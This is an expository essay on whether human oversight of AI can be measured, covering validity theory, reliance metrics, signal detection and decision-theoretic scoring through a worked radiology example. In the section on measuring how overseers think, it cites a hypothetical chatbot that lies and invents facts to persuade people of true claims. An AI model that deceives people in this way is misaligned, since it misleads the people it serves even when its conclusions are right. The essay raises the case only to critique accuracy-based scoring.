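# Can Metrics Capture Human Oversight Competence in AI-Assisted Work?

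## What oversight competence is and what measuring it involves

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to monitor an AI system's operation and output, and to intervene when needed to reduce risk. Hospitals depend on it when software reads medical scans, and employers depend on it when software ranks job applicants. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. The overseer has to notice errors, judge when to rely on the system, think critically about its output and give reasons for the final decision.

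Researchers disagree about whether it is possible to measure how well a person oversees AI. Some score overseers' decisions against known answers. Others record how overseers work, through clicks, timing or gaze. Still others ask experienced practitioners to watch and judge. Sceptics hold that no measure of behaviour fully captures good judgement. Comparing these positions requires knowing what oversight competence is and what measuring a competence involves.

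### An overseer at work

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who checks head scans for acute bleeding. An AI tool highlights suspect regions on each scan and gives a probability that the patient has a haemorrhage. Suppose the tool returns a low probability, but the radiologist sees a small bleed that it missed. She decides that the output puts the patient at risk, overrides it and changes the report. She may also tell the hospital's clinical safety officer, who watches for patterns across many patients. False alarms matter too, because they can lead to treatment that the patient does not need.

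The framework, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity aimed at "sufficiently mitigating risks" when people use an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy authority, has a similar definition but requires only that a person monitors, evaluates and is able to intervene (EDPS, 2025), so someone could meet it and still prevent very little harm.

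Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways in which human oversight can reduce harm. In handover, the human takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, as when the tool crashes and a radiologist reads the scan alone. In error detection, she has to spot a bad output while the tool appears to be working normally, and decide whether to override it. In synergy, she has to correct the tool where it is wrong and leave it alone where it is right, ideally so that the two together do better than either would alone. A radiologist could be excellent at handover and poor at synergy, for example because she keeps overruling correct outputs. So a claim that someone is a competent overseer is incomplete unless the kind of oversight is specified.

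There is some disagreement about whether the radiologist in this example is an overseer. Baum and Laux, whose taxonomy appears in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), distinguish a human *in* the loop, whose contribution the process needs to produce any output, from a human *on* the loop, who stands outside the process and can correct it. They count only the second as oversight proper. If no report leaves the department until the radiologist writes it, she is in the loop, and the senior colleague who audits her reports is on it. Gaube and colleagues treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can hold together. This broader reading fits ordinary workplaces better, but it makes measurement harder because the radiologist makes a diagnosis and oversees the system in the same moment when she clicks "accept", and a log of clicks does not separate the two. The stricter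 account is a useful reminder that checking a system requires judgement at least partly independent of it.

### Competence and performance

Oversight competence is the radiologist's lasting ability to oversee the tool well, while performance is what she did with one scan on one shift. Performance is evidence of competence, but a few cases are only weak evidence. An expert can miss a bleed at the end of a night shift, and a novice can have a good week because the tool happened to make no mistakes.

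Performance also depends heavily on factors outside the person. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the task of picking out signs of trouble from harmless variation. For monitoring to succeed, the relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. She then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the time she has. If the hospital buys an interface that hides the tool's uncertainty, or halves the time allowed per scan, her results may worsen even though her ability hasn't changed.

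Performance can also hold up while competence decays. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people keep the competence to oversee an AI system through practice, and that the AI now does the work that gave them that practice. Gaube and colleagues also raise concerns about reduced practice and missing feedback. With a very accurate tool, a department's results could stay excellent for years while its radiologists slowly lost the ability to read a scan unaided. The loss would come to light at a handover, when the radiologists needed that ability to take over from the tool.

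Three capacities within oversight competence account for most of the difficulty in measuring it. One is judging when to rely on the system. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Automation bias, a common cause of over-reliance, is the tendency to favour an automated system's recommendation over one's own checking or contradictory evidence.

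Oversight competence also includes critical reflection, which is examining one's own assumptions and the grounds for an output before accepting it. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) criticize laws and guidelines for requiring effective oversight without defining it as a capacity that people can develop. They describe it as "a form of practical wisdom", the ability to pause before acting, examine the motives and values at work, and know when to depend on a technology and when to resist it. Their concept applies to anyone who encounters AI in daily life, not just a clinician checking a scan. This breadth makes it an inspiring goal for education but a rather loose specification for a test.

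The last capacity is reason-giving, which means stating why one accepted or overrode an output. The documentation template in *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes a place to record the reasons for decisions, for accountability and audit. A person can have one of these capacities and lack another. A radiologist may correctly override the tool on a hunch she cannot explain, while her colleague may write an elegant justification for a wrong call.

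### From a quality to a score

Nobody can observe a person's oversight competence directly. Psychologists have long dealt with this difficulty, and most of their vocabulary for it goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which defines a *construct* as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

Cronbach and Meehl use hunger as an example. A researcher might measure it by recording the hours since a person's last meal. This is an *operationalisation*, a rule that turns the construct into something one can record and score. The number of hours is a *proxy*, a recordable quantity that stands in for the construct. It has excellent *reliability*, which is consistency across repeated measurements or across different people doing the measuring, because two researchers timing the same interval will agree to the minute.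 But Cronbach and Meehl point out that a theorist who thinks of hunger as a bodily need will not accept hours as its equivalent, because the number of hours does not reflect the energy spent in the meantime. Someone who ran all morning gets the same score as someone who sat at a desk, if they last ate at the same time. The proxy therefore falls short on *construct validity*, the degree to which a score reflects the construct and not something else, and measuring the time more precisely would not fix this.

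For the radiologist, one obvious proxy is the share of seeded errors she catches, which are known mistakes placed on purpose among real outputs. The measure would be reliable if she caught about the same share next month. But Cronbach and Meehl note that stability counts in a test's favor only if the theory of the construct predicts it. If oversight competence is a lasting ability, scores should be stable over weeks. If the World Economic Forum is also right about lost practice, they should fall over years of passive checking, and a score that never changed would be a reason to doubt the measure.

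When there is no perfect measure to compare a test against, Cronbach and Meehl propose establishing its validity by spelling out a network of expected relations and checking whether the data fit. If the catch rate reflects an ability to detect the tool's errors, it should rise after training on how the tool fails and have little to do with typing speed. Each result that fits adds support, and repeated misfits count against the test, the theory or both.

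They also show how to put rough numbers on the answer. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Take a supposed test of creativity, where creativity by definition excludes factual knowledge. If its scores correlate 0.40 with an arithmetic test, at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in them has nothing to do with creativity. If they correlate 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound for the share that does reflect creativity. That share is therefore tentatively between 36 and 84 per cent, and further studies would have to narrow the range. Validity comes in degrees, so saying only that a test "is valid" leaves out how valid it is.

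In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service extended this idea, arguing that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, not to the test itself. The radiologist's catch rate might well support the claim that she notices this sort of error in this software, but it may not support the claim that she is fit to oversee the tool unsupervised. Messick names two general threats to validity. *Construct underrepresentation* occurs when an assessment is too narrow, as a catch rate would be if oversight competence includes giving reasons. *Construct-irrelevant variance* occurs when something other than the competence being measured affects the score. For example, seeded errors that are cruder than real ones would raise everyone's scores, and a badly designed, cluttered screen would lower them.

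What counts as irrelevant is open to argument. Messick observes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas is noise in a test of mathematical knowledge, but a proper part of a broader construct such as "mathematical power". Domain expertise raises the same problem in measuring oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports that overseers are typically either domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or oversight experts, who have trained in detecting AI failures. A radiologist may catch an AI tool's errors mainly because she reads scans well. That skill belongs in a measure of how well she oversees this tool. It would contaminate a measure of her general ability to supervise AI systems, and her score would be weak evidence of how she might do with software that screens job applicants.

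Messick also applies these standards to every way of observing people, including ratings, portfolios and work samples. An expert assessor who watches the radiologist for a day produces a score in Messick's sense, and that score needs validating as much as a catch rate does.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. Earlier theory focuses on correlation and the meaning of scores rather than on cause. Under their definition, a valid test of oversight competence requires that oversight competence be a single attribute that differs between people and makes their scores differ. It may instead be a bundle of separate skills that share a name. In that case, a single overall score would not measure any particular attribute, even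 if each skill had a decent measure of its own.

### Three claims about what metrics cannot do

Sceptics about measuring oversight tend to switch between three claims without saying so. They may mean that the capacities involved are hard to measure, that current metrics measure something else, or that no behavioural metric could capture them.

The claim of difficulty is the easiest to support. Gaube and colleagues themselves write that criteria for compliance with oversight rules are difficult to operationalise, and that standard evaluation methods may not suffice for something so dependent on its organisational setting. But difficulty is a reason to spend more effort, and *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) replies along these lines. It concedes that perfect objectivity about good collaboration is elusive, but argues that parts of good collaboration can still be translated into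 observable behaviour. For oversight, it prioritises the error detection rate and how well people sustain attention. These choices operationalise oversight competence, but their validity as measures remains to be shown.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Sixteen scored the accuracy of final decisions, eight counted how often people agreed with the AI, and eight counted how often they switched to its answer. None of these measures alone shows whether a person can tell good advice from bad. If a tool is right on 95 scans out of 100 and a radiologist accepts every answer without looking at the scans, her accuracy is 95 per cent. Thirteen of the 22 studies also measured over-reliance directly. But the review included only studies with some objective measure of appropriate reliance and left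 out those that tracked only agreement or accuracy, so research on AI advice as a whole probably measures appropriate reliance less well. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants, which makes it hard to say what the scores would mean for a practising clinician.

Psychology as a whole has a related problem. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers carry out the validation that Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. The missing studies still need to be done, and they might show that some of these measures are valid.

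Evidence that many behavioural metrics are bad does not establish that none could capture these capacities. Cronbach and Meehl's history of the thermometer shows why. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the mercury column because it roughly agreed with touch. It then proved more consistent than touch, theory later explained why it worked, and touch no longer mattered much as a standard. A critic could have correctly faulted every early thermometer and still been wrong to conclude that no instrument could measure temperature.

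Hathcoat, writing on validity in *Practical Assessment, Research & Evaluation*, distinguishes whether an attribute is real from whether and how we can come to know it. A sceptic can therefore accept that good judgement is real and deny that scores will ever measure it. She would have more trouble claiming that it never shows in what the overseer does. Cronbach and Meehl admit a construct to science only if it bears on behaviour, and there is a practical reason to agree with them, because a capacity that never changed what a radiologist did would never help a patient. The sceptic's more defensible position is that judgement does show in behaviour but no rule fixed in advance identifies it, since what good judgement requires changes from case to case.

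That version needs an argument about the nature of judgement, or a convincing case of two overseers whose recorded behaviour matches in every respect while their judgement differs. Describing oversight in terms of wisdom provides neither. Xie and Cullen describe it that way, and they are also developing instruments to measure the wider capacity to which they say oversight belongs. One good metric would not completely refute the sceptic either, since a well-validated catch rate could settle the question for error detection and leave it open for critical reflection.

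## The case for measuring competence from decisions

The case for scoring decisions is that an overseer's job is to make good ones. A hospital has a radiologist review an AI tool's outputs so that she will stop the wrong ones and let the right ones through. If she can tell them apart, she will accept right outputs more often than wrong ones, and anyone who knows the correct answers can count how often she accepts each. Supporters of scoring can grant that she may have admirable qualities that never affect her decisions, and still argue that oversight doesn't need them because they never help a patient.

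Proponents also argue that decisions can be scored without a rule fixed in advance for identifying good judgement, which sceptics say cannot exist. Scoring requires the right answer to each case, which can come later from a biopsy or a follow-up scan. An examiner can then see that a radiologist was right without knowing how she reached her conclusion.

What people say about relying on AI is a poor guide to what they do, although asking them would be easier than measuring their decisions. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define reliance as an action and trust as an attitude. A customer may distrust a bank adviser but still follow the advice as the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular tip. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants' questionnaire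 answers about trust and their intention to rely on the system correlated 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the answers accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Noise in both measures probably explains some of the rest. Even so, an employer who certified overseers by questionnaire would learn little about how they decide.

### Impressions against scoring rules

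The natural alternative to a score is an experienced person's overall impression. Psychologists have compared the two since Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which looked at how well clinicians and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as success in training or a return to prison. The formulas did at least as well in nearly every study he found. In 1979 Robyn Dawes showed that even adding up the relevant variables with equal weights was often enough to beat the experts. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in 2000 and found mechanical prediction about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The two methods were about equally accurate in many of those studies, and the clinicians were clearly better in a small minority.

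Part of the explanation is that a formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, while a person weighs them differently when tired or after a memorable case. Dawes thought experts were good at knowing what to look for but much worse at combining what they found.

This record is evidence against relying on a supervisor's general impression to decide who is a competent overseer when scored cases are available. The evidence is indirect, because the studies mostly tested predictions of outcomes such as reoffending or recovery, not of how well someone would supervise software. They also compared ways of combining information, so a mechanical rule could still use an assessor's ratings as an input.

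The record also bears on the overseer, who, like Meehl's clinician, must decide whether to overrule a formula. Meehl imagined a formula that predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and an observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, but people tend to see such exceptions more often than they occur. The simplest way to find out whether a radiologist's overrides are justified is to count how many turned out to be correct.

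### Counting reliance

Suppose a radiologist reviews 100 head scans, deciding only whether each one shows a bleed. An AI tool is right on 80 of them. A hospital would want a much better tool, but frequent errors make the arithmetic easier to follow. Without the tool, she is right on 60 of those 80 scans and on 10 of the 20 that the tool gets wrong, so her accuracy is 70 per cent.

She then sees the tool's answers and keeps her own where the tool agrees with her. It contradicts her on the other 30 scans. The tool is right on 20 of these, and she switches to its answer on 15 of them. She was right on the remaining 10, and she keeps her answer on 4 of them. Her final accuracy is 60 + 15 + 4, or 79 per cent, which is nine points better than she managed alone and one point worse than the tool alone.

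Raees and Papangelis sort the ways researchers score such results into three views, which they call traditional, appropriateness and dominance. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, ten use the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The table applies their labels to the 100 scans.

| Her first answer | Tool's answer | Her final answer | Scans | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
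|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
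| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

The traditional approach uses only the tool's answer and her final answer. She accepted 16 of the tool's 20 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 80 per cent, and rejected 5 of its 80 right answers, an under-reliance rate of about 6 per cent.

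Schemmer and colleagues object that this count mixes two different failures. On six of the 16 scans, she gave up a right answer after seeing the tool's wrong one. On the other ten, she had already made the same mistake, and the tool only confirmed it. They consider the difference ethically important because the advice led her astray in the first group, whereas in the second she lacked the skill to solve the case anyway. They borrow a procedure from research on human advice, in which a person answers, sees the advice, and then answers again. They leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, since nobody can tell whether the person was then relying on the AI or on herself. They calculate two ratios from the remaining 30 scans, on which the tool contradicted her.

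Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which she switched to the tool's answer, out of those where she was wrong and the tool was right:

RAIR = 15 / (15 + 5) = 0.75

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which she kept her answer, out of those where she was right and the tool was wrong:

RSR = 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.40

Neither ratio means much without the other. Someone who always switches gets an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never switches gets the reverse. What matters is whether she switches more often when the tool is right. She does, but only slightly, switching 75 per cent of the time when it is right and 60 per cent when it is wrong. If she had made the same number of switches at random among the 30 scans, her expected final accuracy would have been 77 per cent, so her ability to tell good advice from bad gave her two more correct scans.

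The choice of denominator can also change the over-reliance rate a great deal. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of right first answers that a person changed to wrong ones, divided by all initial disagreements. By that definition, the radiologist's over-reliance is 6 out of 30, or 20 per cent. Dividing instead by the scans on which she could have made that mistake gives 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent. The same afternoon's work can therefore yield a rate of 20, 60 or 80 per cent, so a hospital's maximum rate is not a standard unless the hospital also specifies the formula. The RSR formula printed in the same appendix has the same numerator and denominator, so it would give everyone a perfect score.

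The small counts also make it hard to grade individuals. Her RSR rests on 10 scans, and by the usual 95 per cent interval, a result of 4 out of 10 is compatible with a long-run rate from about 0.12 to 0.74. Such scans are even harder to collect when the tool is rarely wrong.

The dominance view, which Raees and Papangelis trace to work by Cabitza and colleagues in 2023, measures whether the technology's influence on a person does more good than harm. It includes all cases, even those where the AI only confirms the person's first answer. It calls a switch from a wrong answer to a right one "beneficial over-reliance", though this is not over-reliance on the ordinary definition. In the example, the tool's advice corrected the radiologist's answer on 15 scans and led her into error on 6, so it did 2.5 times as much good as harm. That is a fair result for the tool but far too generous as a score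 for the radiologist, because she would have done better by accepting all of its advice.

A net figure can also hide two effects that cancel out. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that participants whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw only the features behind the AI's answer, by somewhere between 0.3 and 32.9 per cent. Their RSR was lower than that of people who saw no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent. The study could not establish whether the AI had a positive overall influence on people who saw examples. The examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI in general, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong.

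### Separating skill from caution

A radiologist might rarely override an AI tool because she can't see its errors, or because she sees them but is reluctant to contradict it. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker applied it to human oversight in 2024, and Gaube and colleagues base their account of monitoring on it.

Treat "the tool is wrong" as the signal and an override as the alarm. She overrode 4 of the 20 wrong answers, a hit rate of 0.20, and 5 of the 80 right ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.0625. The theory supposes that each scan gives her some amount of evidence that the tool is wrong, and that this amount varies from scan to scan along a bell curve. The curve for the tool's wrong answers lies further along than the curve for its right ones, and she overrides whenever the evidence passes some threshold. The function *z* converts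 a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, and two formulas follow:

d′ = z(0.20) − z(0.0625) = −0.84 + 1.53 = 0.69

c = −½ × [z(0.20) + z(0.0625)] = −½ × (−0.84 − 1.53) = 1.19

The first quantity, d-prime, is the distance between the two curves and measures how well she tells right outputs from wrong ones. At 0, she can't tell them apart at all. The second, the criterion, measures how much evidence she wants before she overrides an output. At 0, she leans neither way, and a positive value means she is reluctant to override.

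The same calculation works for her first answers, because disagreeing with the tool in a two-option task means calling it wrong. Before she saw its advice, she disagreed with it on 10 of its 20 errors and 20 of its 80 right answers, which gives a d-prime of 0.67 and a criterion of 0.34. The advice barely changed her discrimination but made her much more reluctant to disagree. Her accuracy still rose from 70 to 79 per cent, because deferring to a tool that is usually right helps even someone who can't tell when it is wrong. A manager looking only at accuracy might conclude that she had become a better judge of the tool.

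A similar pattern may explain some experimental successes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

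Discrimination also limits how much an overseer can gain by being more or less cautious. With a d-prime of 0.69 and a tool that errs on one scan in five, the radiologist would make the most correct decisions with a criterion of about 2.0, which means overriding almost nothing. She would then be right about 80.2 per cent of the time, barely better than the 80 per cent she would get by accepting every output. Telling her to be more or less sceptical would achieve very little, so she needs to get better at spotting the errors.

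That calculation assumes that a missed error and a needless override are equally bad. If missing a tool error is four times as bad, the best criterion drops to 0, and her criterion of 1.19 is much too deferential. Signal detection can describe her caution, but someone has to decide the right level, which in a hospital depends on the consequences for patients.

### What each kind of mistake costs

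Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, start from a contradiction that also appears in the radiologist's results. She did worse than the tool alone, so it seems she should have followed it more. Yet she accepted 16 wrong answers and rejected only 5 right ones, so it seems she should have followed it less. Guo and colleagues think both conclusions come from confusing how often a person follows the AI with whether she follows it on the right occasions. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* similarly criticises researchers for often treating reliance and decision quality as the same thing. The radiologist agreed with the tool on 91 scans and overrode it on nine. Her accuracy would have been 89 per cent if all nine overrides had fallen on the tool's errors, and 71 per cent if they had all fallen on its right answers.

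Their framework defines a person's reliance level as the probability that she takes the AI's answer when it differs from her own. For the radiologist that is 21 out of 30, or 0.70. They then compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same cases, her first answers and the AI's answers, and chooses between the two as well as anyone could. Four figures are needed:

- The baseline is the better of the AI alone and the human alone, which is 80.
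- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. If she always picks the right answer when the two differ, she gets all but the 10 scans on which both are wrong, which is 90.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score if she has to follow the AI as often as the real person did. The best reliance level is 20 out of 30. Following the AI 21 times forces one mistake, so the figure is 89.
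- The actual score is 79.

Guo and colleagues measure losses as fractions of the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is what a perfect combination of human and AI could add, 10 points here. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and here it is (90 − 89) / 10 = 0.1. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions, and here it is (89 − 79) / 10 = 1.0. The radiologist relied on the tool about as often as she should have, and nearly all her loss came from choosing badly when to rely on it. The two losses add up to more than 1 because she finished below the baseline.

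The benchmark of 90 is an optimistic estimate of what an ideal decision-maker could achieve, since it assumes that every scan contains something that reveals who is right, and some scans may not. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that scoring against the known answers gives an upper bound. They also compute a lower bound by grouping similar cases and finding the best policy for each group, and they report that their conclusions hold under both.

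Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one of them, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with questions from the American law school admission test, and suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but find that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. A course on where this particular system tends to fail would therefore address a larger problem than a course that teaches people to trust the AI less.

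In another of the experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even a perfect combination of their judgments would have improved only marginally on the AI alone, so no participant could have shown much skill at combining them. Low scores in such a study reflect the choice of task more than the participants' skill. The same would be true of a test that had radiologists check a tool on the kind of scan it reads best.

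### The metrics in use

Researchers have not settled on one of these methods. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used RAIR and nine used RSR. Only eight measured under-reliance, fewer than measured over-reliance, although rejecting good advice can also harm a patient. Seven used a simulated AI system, and in half of the studies the researchers acknowledged that testing laypeople on tasks outside their expertise was a limitation. The calculations are sound, but almost no one has applied them to the professionals whose competence is in question.

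Twenty of the studies asked people to answer before they saw the AI's advice, and RAIR and RSR can only be calculated this way. In many workplaces, people don't answer first. If the tool's highlights are already on the screen when the radiologist opens the scan, there is no first answer to record. A hospital could require one, but that might change the behavior being measured, because requiring a first answer is also a known technique for reducing over-reliance. The radiologist might then look more independent in the assessment than she is on an ordinary shift. The size of the effect seems to vary. According to Guo and colleagues, an experiment on predicting re-arrest that compared the two procedures found no clear difference in participants' accuracy.

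*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, applied this kind of scoring to people who check AI output as a task in itself. The study had paid online raters judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate, and compared their verdicts with reference labels from high-quality raters. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7 per cent of the 1,918 sentences, against 75.1 per cent for individual human raters. On the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, however, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, against 71.3 per cent for the majority vote of the human raters. Because human checking was most useful on those sentences, the study tested nine ways of assisting raters with them.

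Overall accuracy on this set differed little between the forms of assistance. Only one, which showed search results and quoted evidence but no verdict, produced a statistically significant improvement over unaided work, from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict reached 86 per cent when the verdict was right but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled. With evidence alone, accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI was right and stayed about level, at 64.0 against 61.5 per cent, when it was wrong. When raters using this evidence decided the low-confidence sentences by majority vote and the AI handled the rest, accuracy reached 91.3 per cent, better than the AI or the people alone.

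This is good evidence that scoring decisions can reveal something useful that impressions would probably miss, but it is weaker evidence about individual competence. Jain and colleagues compared groups of raters who worked under different conditions, and each rater judged only a few dozen sentences. The 91.3 per cent also depends on several people voting on each sentence, whereas a radiologist usually has to decide alone. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge a limitation in their measure of over-reliance, which sorts cases by whether the AI's final verdict was right. An AI can gather sound evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who uses that evidence well is not over-relying.

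In later rounds with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent as raters gained practice. This is expected if the score reflects a skill, though some of the gain may come from who chose to return. The evidence display no longer helped, and raters now did significantly worse with the fullest version of the assistance, which included the AI's verdict and confidence, than they did unaided. A reliance score therefore describes a person using a particular interface at a particular stage of experience. If an employer tests overseers only once, with last year's version of the tool, the scores may be precise but out of date.

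### Is good oversight too subjective to score?

Critics of scoring object that skill at working with an AI system is a matter of opinion, and that a number only makes the opinion look exact. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection against its own proposal and answers it partly with the behavioural measures described earlier and partly with validated questionnaires, which can cover experiences such as mental workload. The answer is stronger for oversight than for collaboration in general, because people will disagree much less about whether a scan showed a bleed, particularly once the surgeon has looked, than about whether a writing session with a chatbot went well.

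Kulveit and colleagues also suggest testing people on new problems without AI help, before and after they have worked with the system. A hospital that did this regularly could catch a slow loss of skill that would go unnoticed while staff and AI together still got good results.

Every score still depends on a value judgement about how much worse it is to miss an error than to raise a false alarm. Guo and colleagues require the evaluator to state this judgement as a scoring rule that assigns a payoff to each outcome. A supervisor who forms an overall impression also weighs misses against false alarms, but nobody else can see the weights. Scoring is better on this point because a hospital and its patients can argue about a published weight.

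The objection is much harder to meet when a task has no agreed right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that most reliance metrics come from tasks with a fixed correct answer and a simple choice between accepting and rejecting. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that the large language models behind chatbots can produce output that is partly correct or a matter of opinion, and that people now consult them about life choices and ethical questions for which no benchmark exists. They still define over-reliance as a behaviour, but accept that it is harder to detect on such questions.

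One remedy is to break the output into pieces small enough to have right answers. Jain and colleagues had raters judge single sentences instead of whole responses because good reference labels were easier to collect that way. Raters could call a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed", but the analysis counted both as "inaccurate". It also counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. That may be reasonable for checking facts in bulk, but it would be a bad way to score a radiologist, because the hospital may want her to admit when she can't tell and pass the scan to a colleague. A better scheme could give her credit for that.

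Checking an AI system's output in smaller pieces doesn't help when the fault lies in the whole. For example, every sentence in an AI-drafted discharge letter might be true, but the letter might omit the one warning the patient needed. A sentence-by-sentence check would find no error by the radiologist or ward doctor who approved it. Scoring that decision requires knowing what the letter should have contained, and for many letters the only way to find out is to ask another experienced clinician.

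## The case for measuring how overseers think as they work

Even when a hospital can't tell whether an approved discharge letter was right, it may be able to find out how carefully the doctor read it. Some researchers recommend measuring this directly, even where right answers exist, because they think decision scores come too late and reveal too little. If the score depends on a biopsy, the patient may have lived with the decision for weeks before the result arrives. A score of "wrong" also doesn't distinguish a radiologist who never looked at the scan from one who studied it and misread a shadow, although the two need different help.

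Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, think that to make a good decision, a person must be able to give her own justified reasons for it. This requires her to analyse the information, weigh the options and question her assumptions. They call this mental work *cognitive engagement*. Reliance ratios don't record it, because they only compare her answers before and after the AI's advice. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, make a similar point about finished work. Someone who uses an AI's text unchanged may have thought hard before deciding that it needed no changes, but nobody could tell from the document.

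In their 2025 position paper *THE GOAL*, Sergeeva and Sergeeva object to judging how well people think by what they end up believing. They imagine a chatbot that tries to persuade people of true claims by lying, inventing facts and using every other trick available. More people believe true things afterwards, but they haven't thought any more critically.

This is a good objection to scoring people on accuracy alone. It is weaker against measures that separate right advice from wrong. People who fall for the chatbot's tricks would presumably accept false claims just as readily, and a test that included false claims would show this.

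### Defining critical thinking

Researchers who want to measure engagement usually mean critical thinking, but its definitions are hard to turn into a score. The educational philosopher Robert Ennis defines it as "reasonable reflective thinking focused on deciding what to believe or do". Sergeeva and Sergeeva complain that this doesn't specify what makes thinking reasonable or reflective. Ennis offers some observable signs, such as giving clear reasons and seriously considering other points of view, but he says the list is incomplete. A person could therefore think critically without showing any of them, so an observer who saw none couldn't tell whether the person was thinking critically.

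The other standard definition comes from a consensus statement by Peter Facione. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking*, a committee of the American Philosophical Association commissioned it in 1987 for use in teaching and assessment. Facione describes critical thinking as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment" that results in interpretation, analysis, evaluation and inference, as well as an explanation of the considerations behind the judgment. This definition is more detailed, but each item it lists is another mental act that somebody has to record. Read strictly, it also excludes the judgment of a radiologist who correctly overrides the tool on a hunch she can't explain.

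Lee and colleagues use an older scheme, Bloom's taxonomy, which divides thinking into recalling, understanding, applying, analysing, synthesising and evaluating. They chose it partly because its six clearly defined activities suit a survey. Scholars still disagree about which of these activities count as critical thinking, and about whether it is a skill at all apart from knowledge of a subject. If critical thinking isn't a separate skill, a general test of it will help very little in identifying who can spot a tool's mistakes on head scans.

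### Critical-thinking tests

Even so, several standardised tests of critical thinking exist. The California Critical Thinking Skills Test measures the ability to analyse, infer, explain, evaluate and interpret. Level Z, the advanced version of the Cornell test, covers deduction, spotting fallacies and judging whether supporting statements are reliable. Both are multiple-choice and marked against an answer key. The Ennis-Weir test asks for an essay instead, and a grader uses a scoring guide to judge whether the writer has understood the problem, identified reasons and assumptions, and argued a position without irrelevance or emotional appeals.

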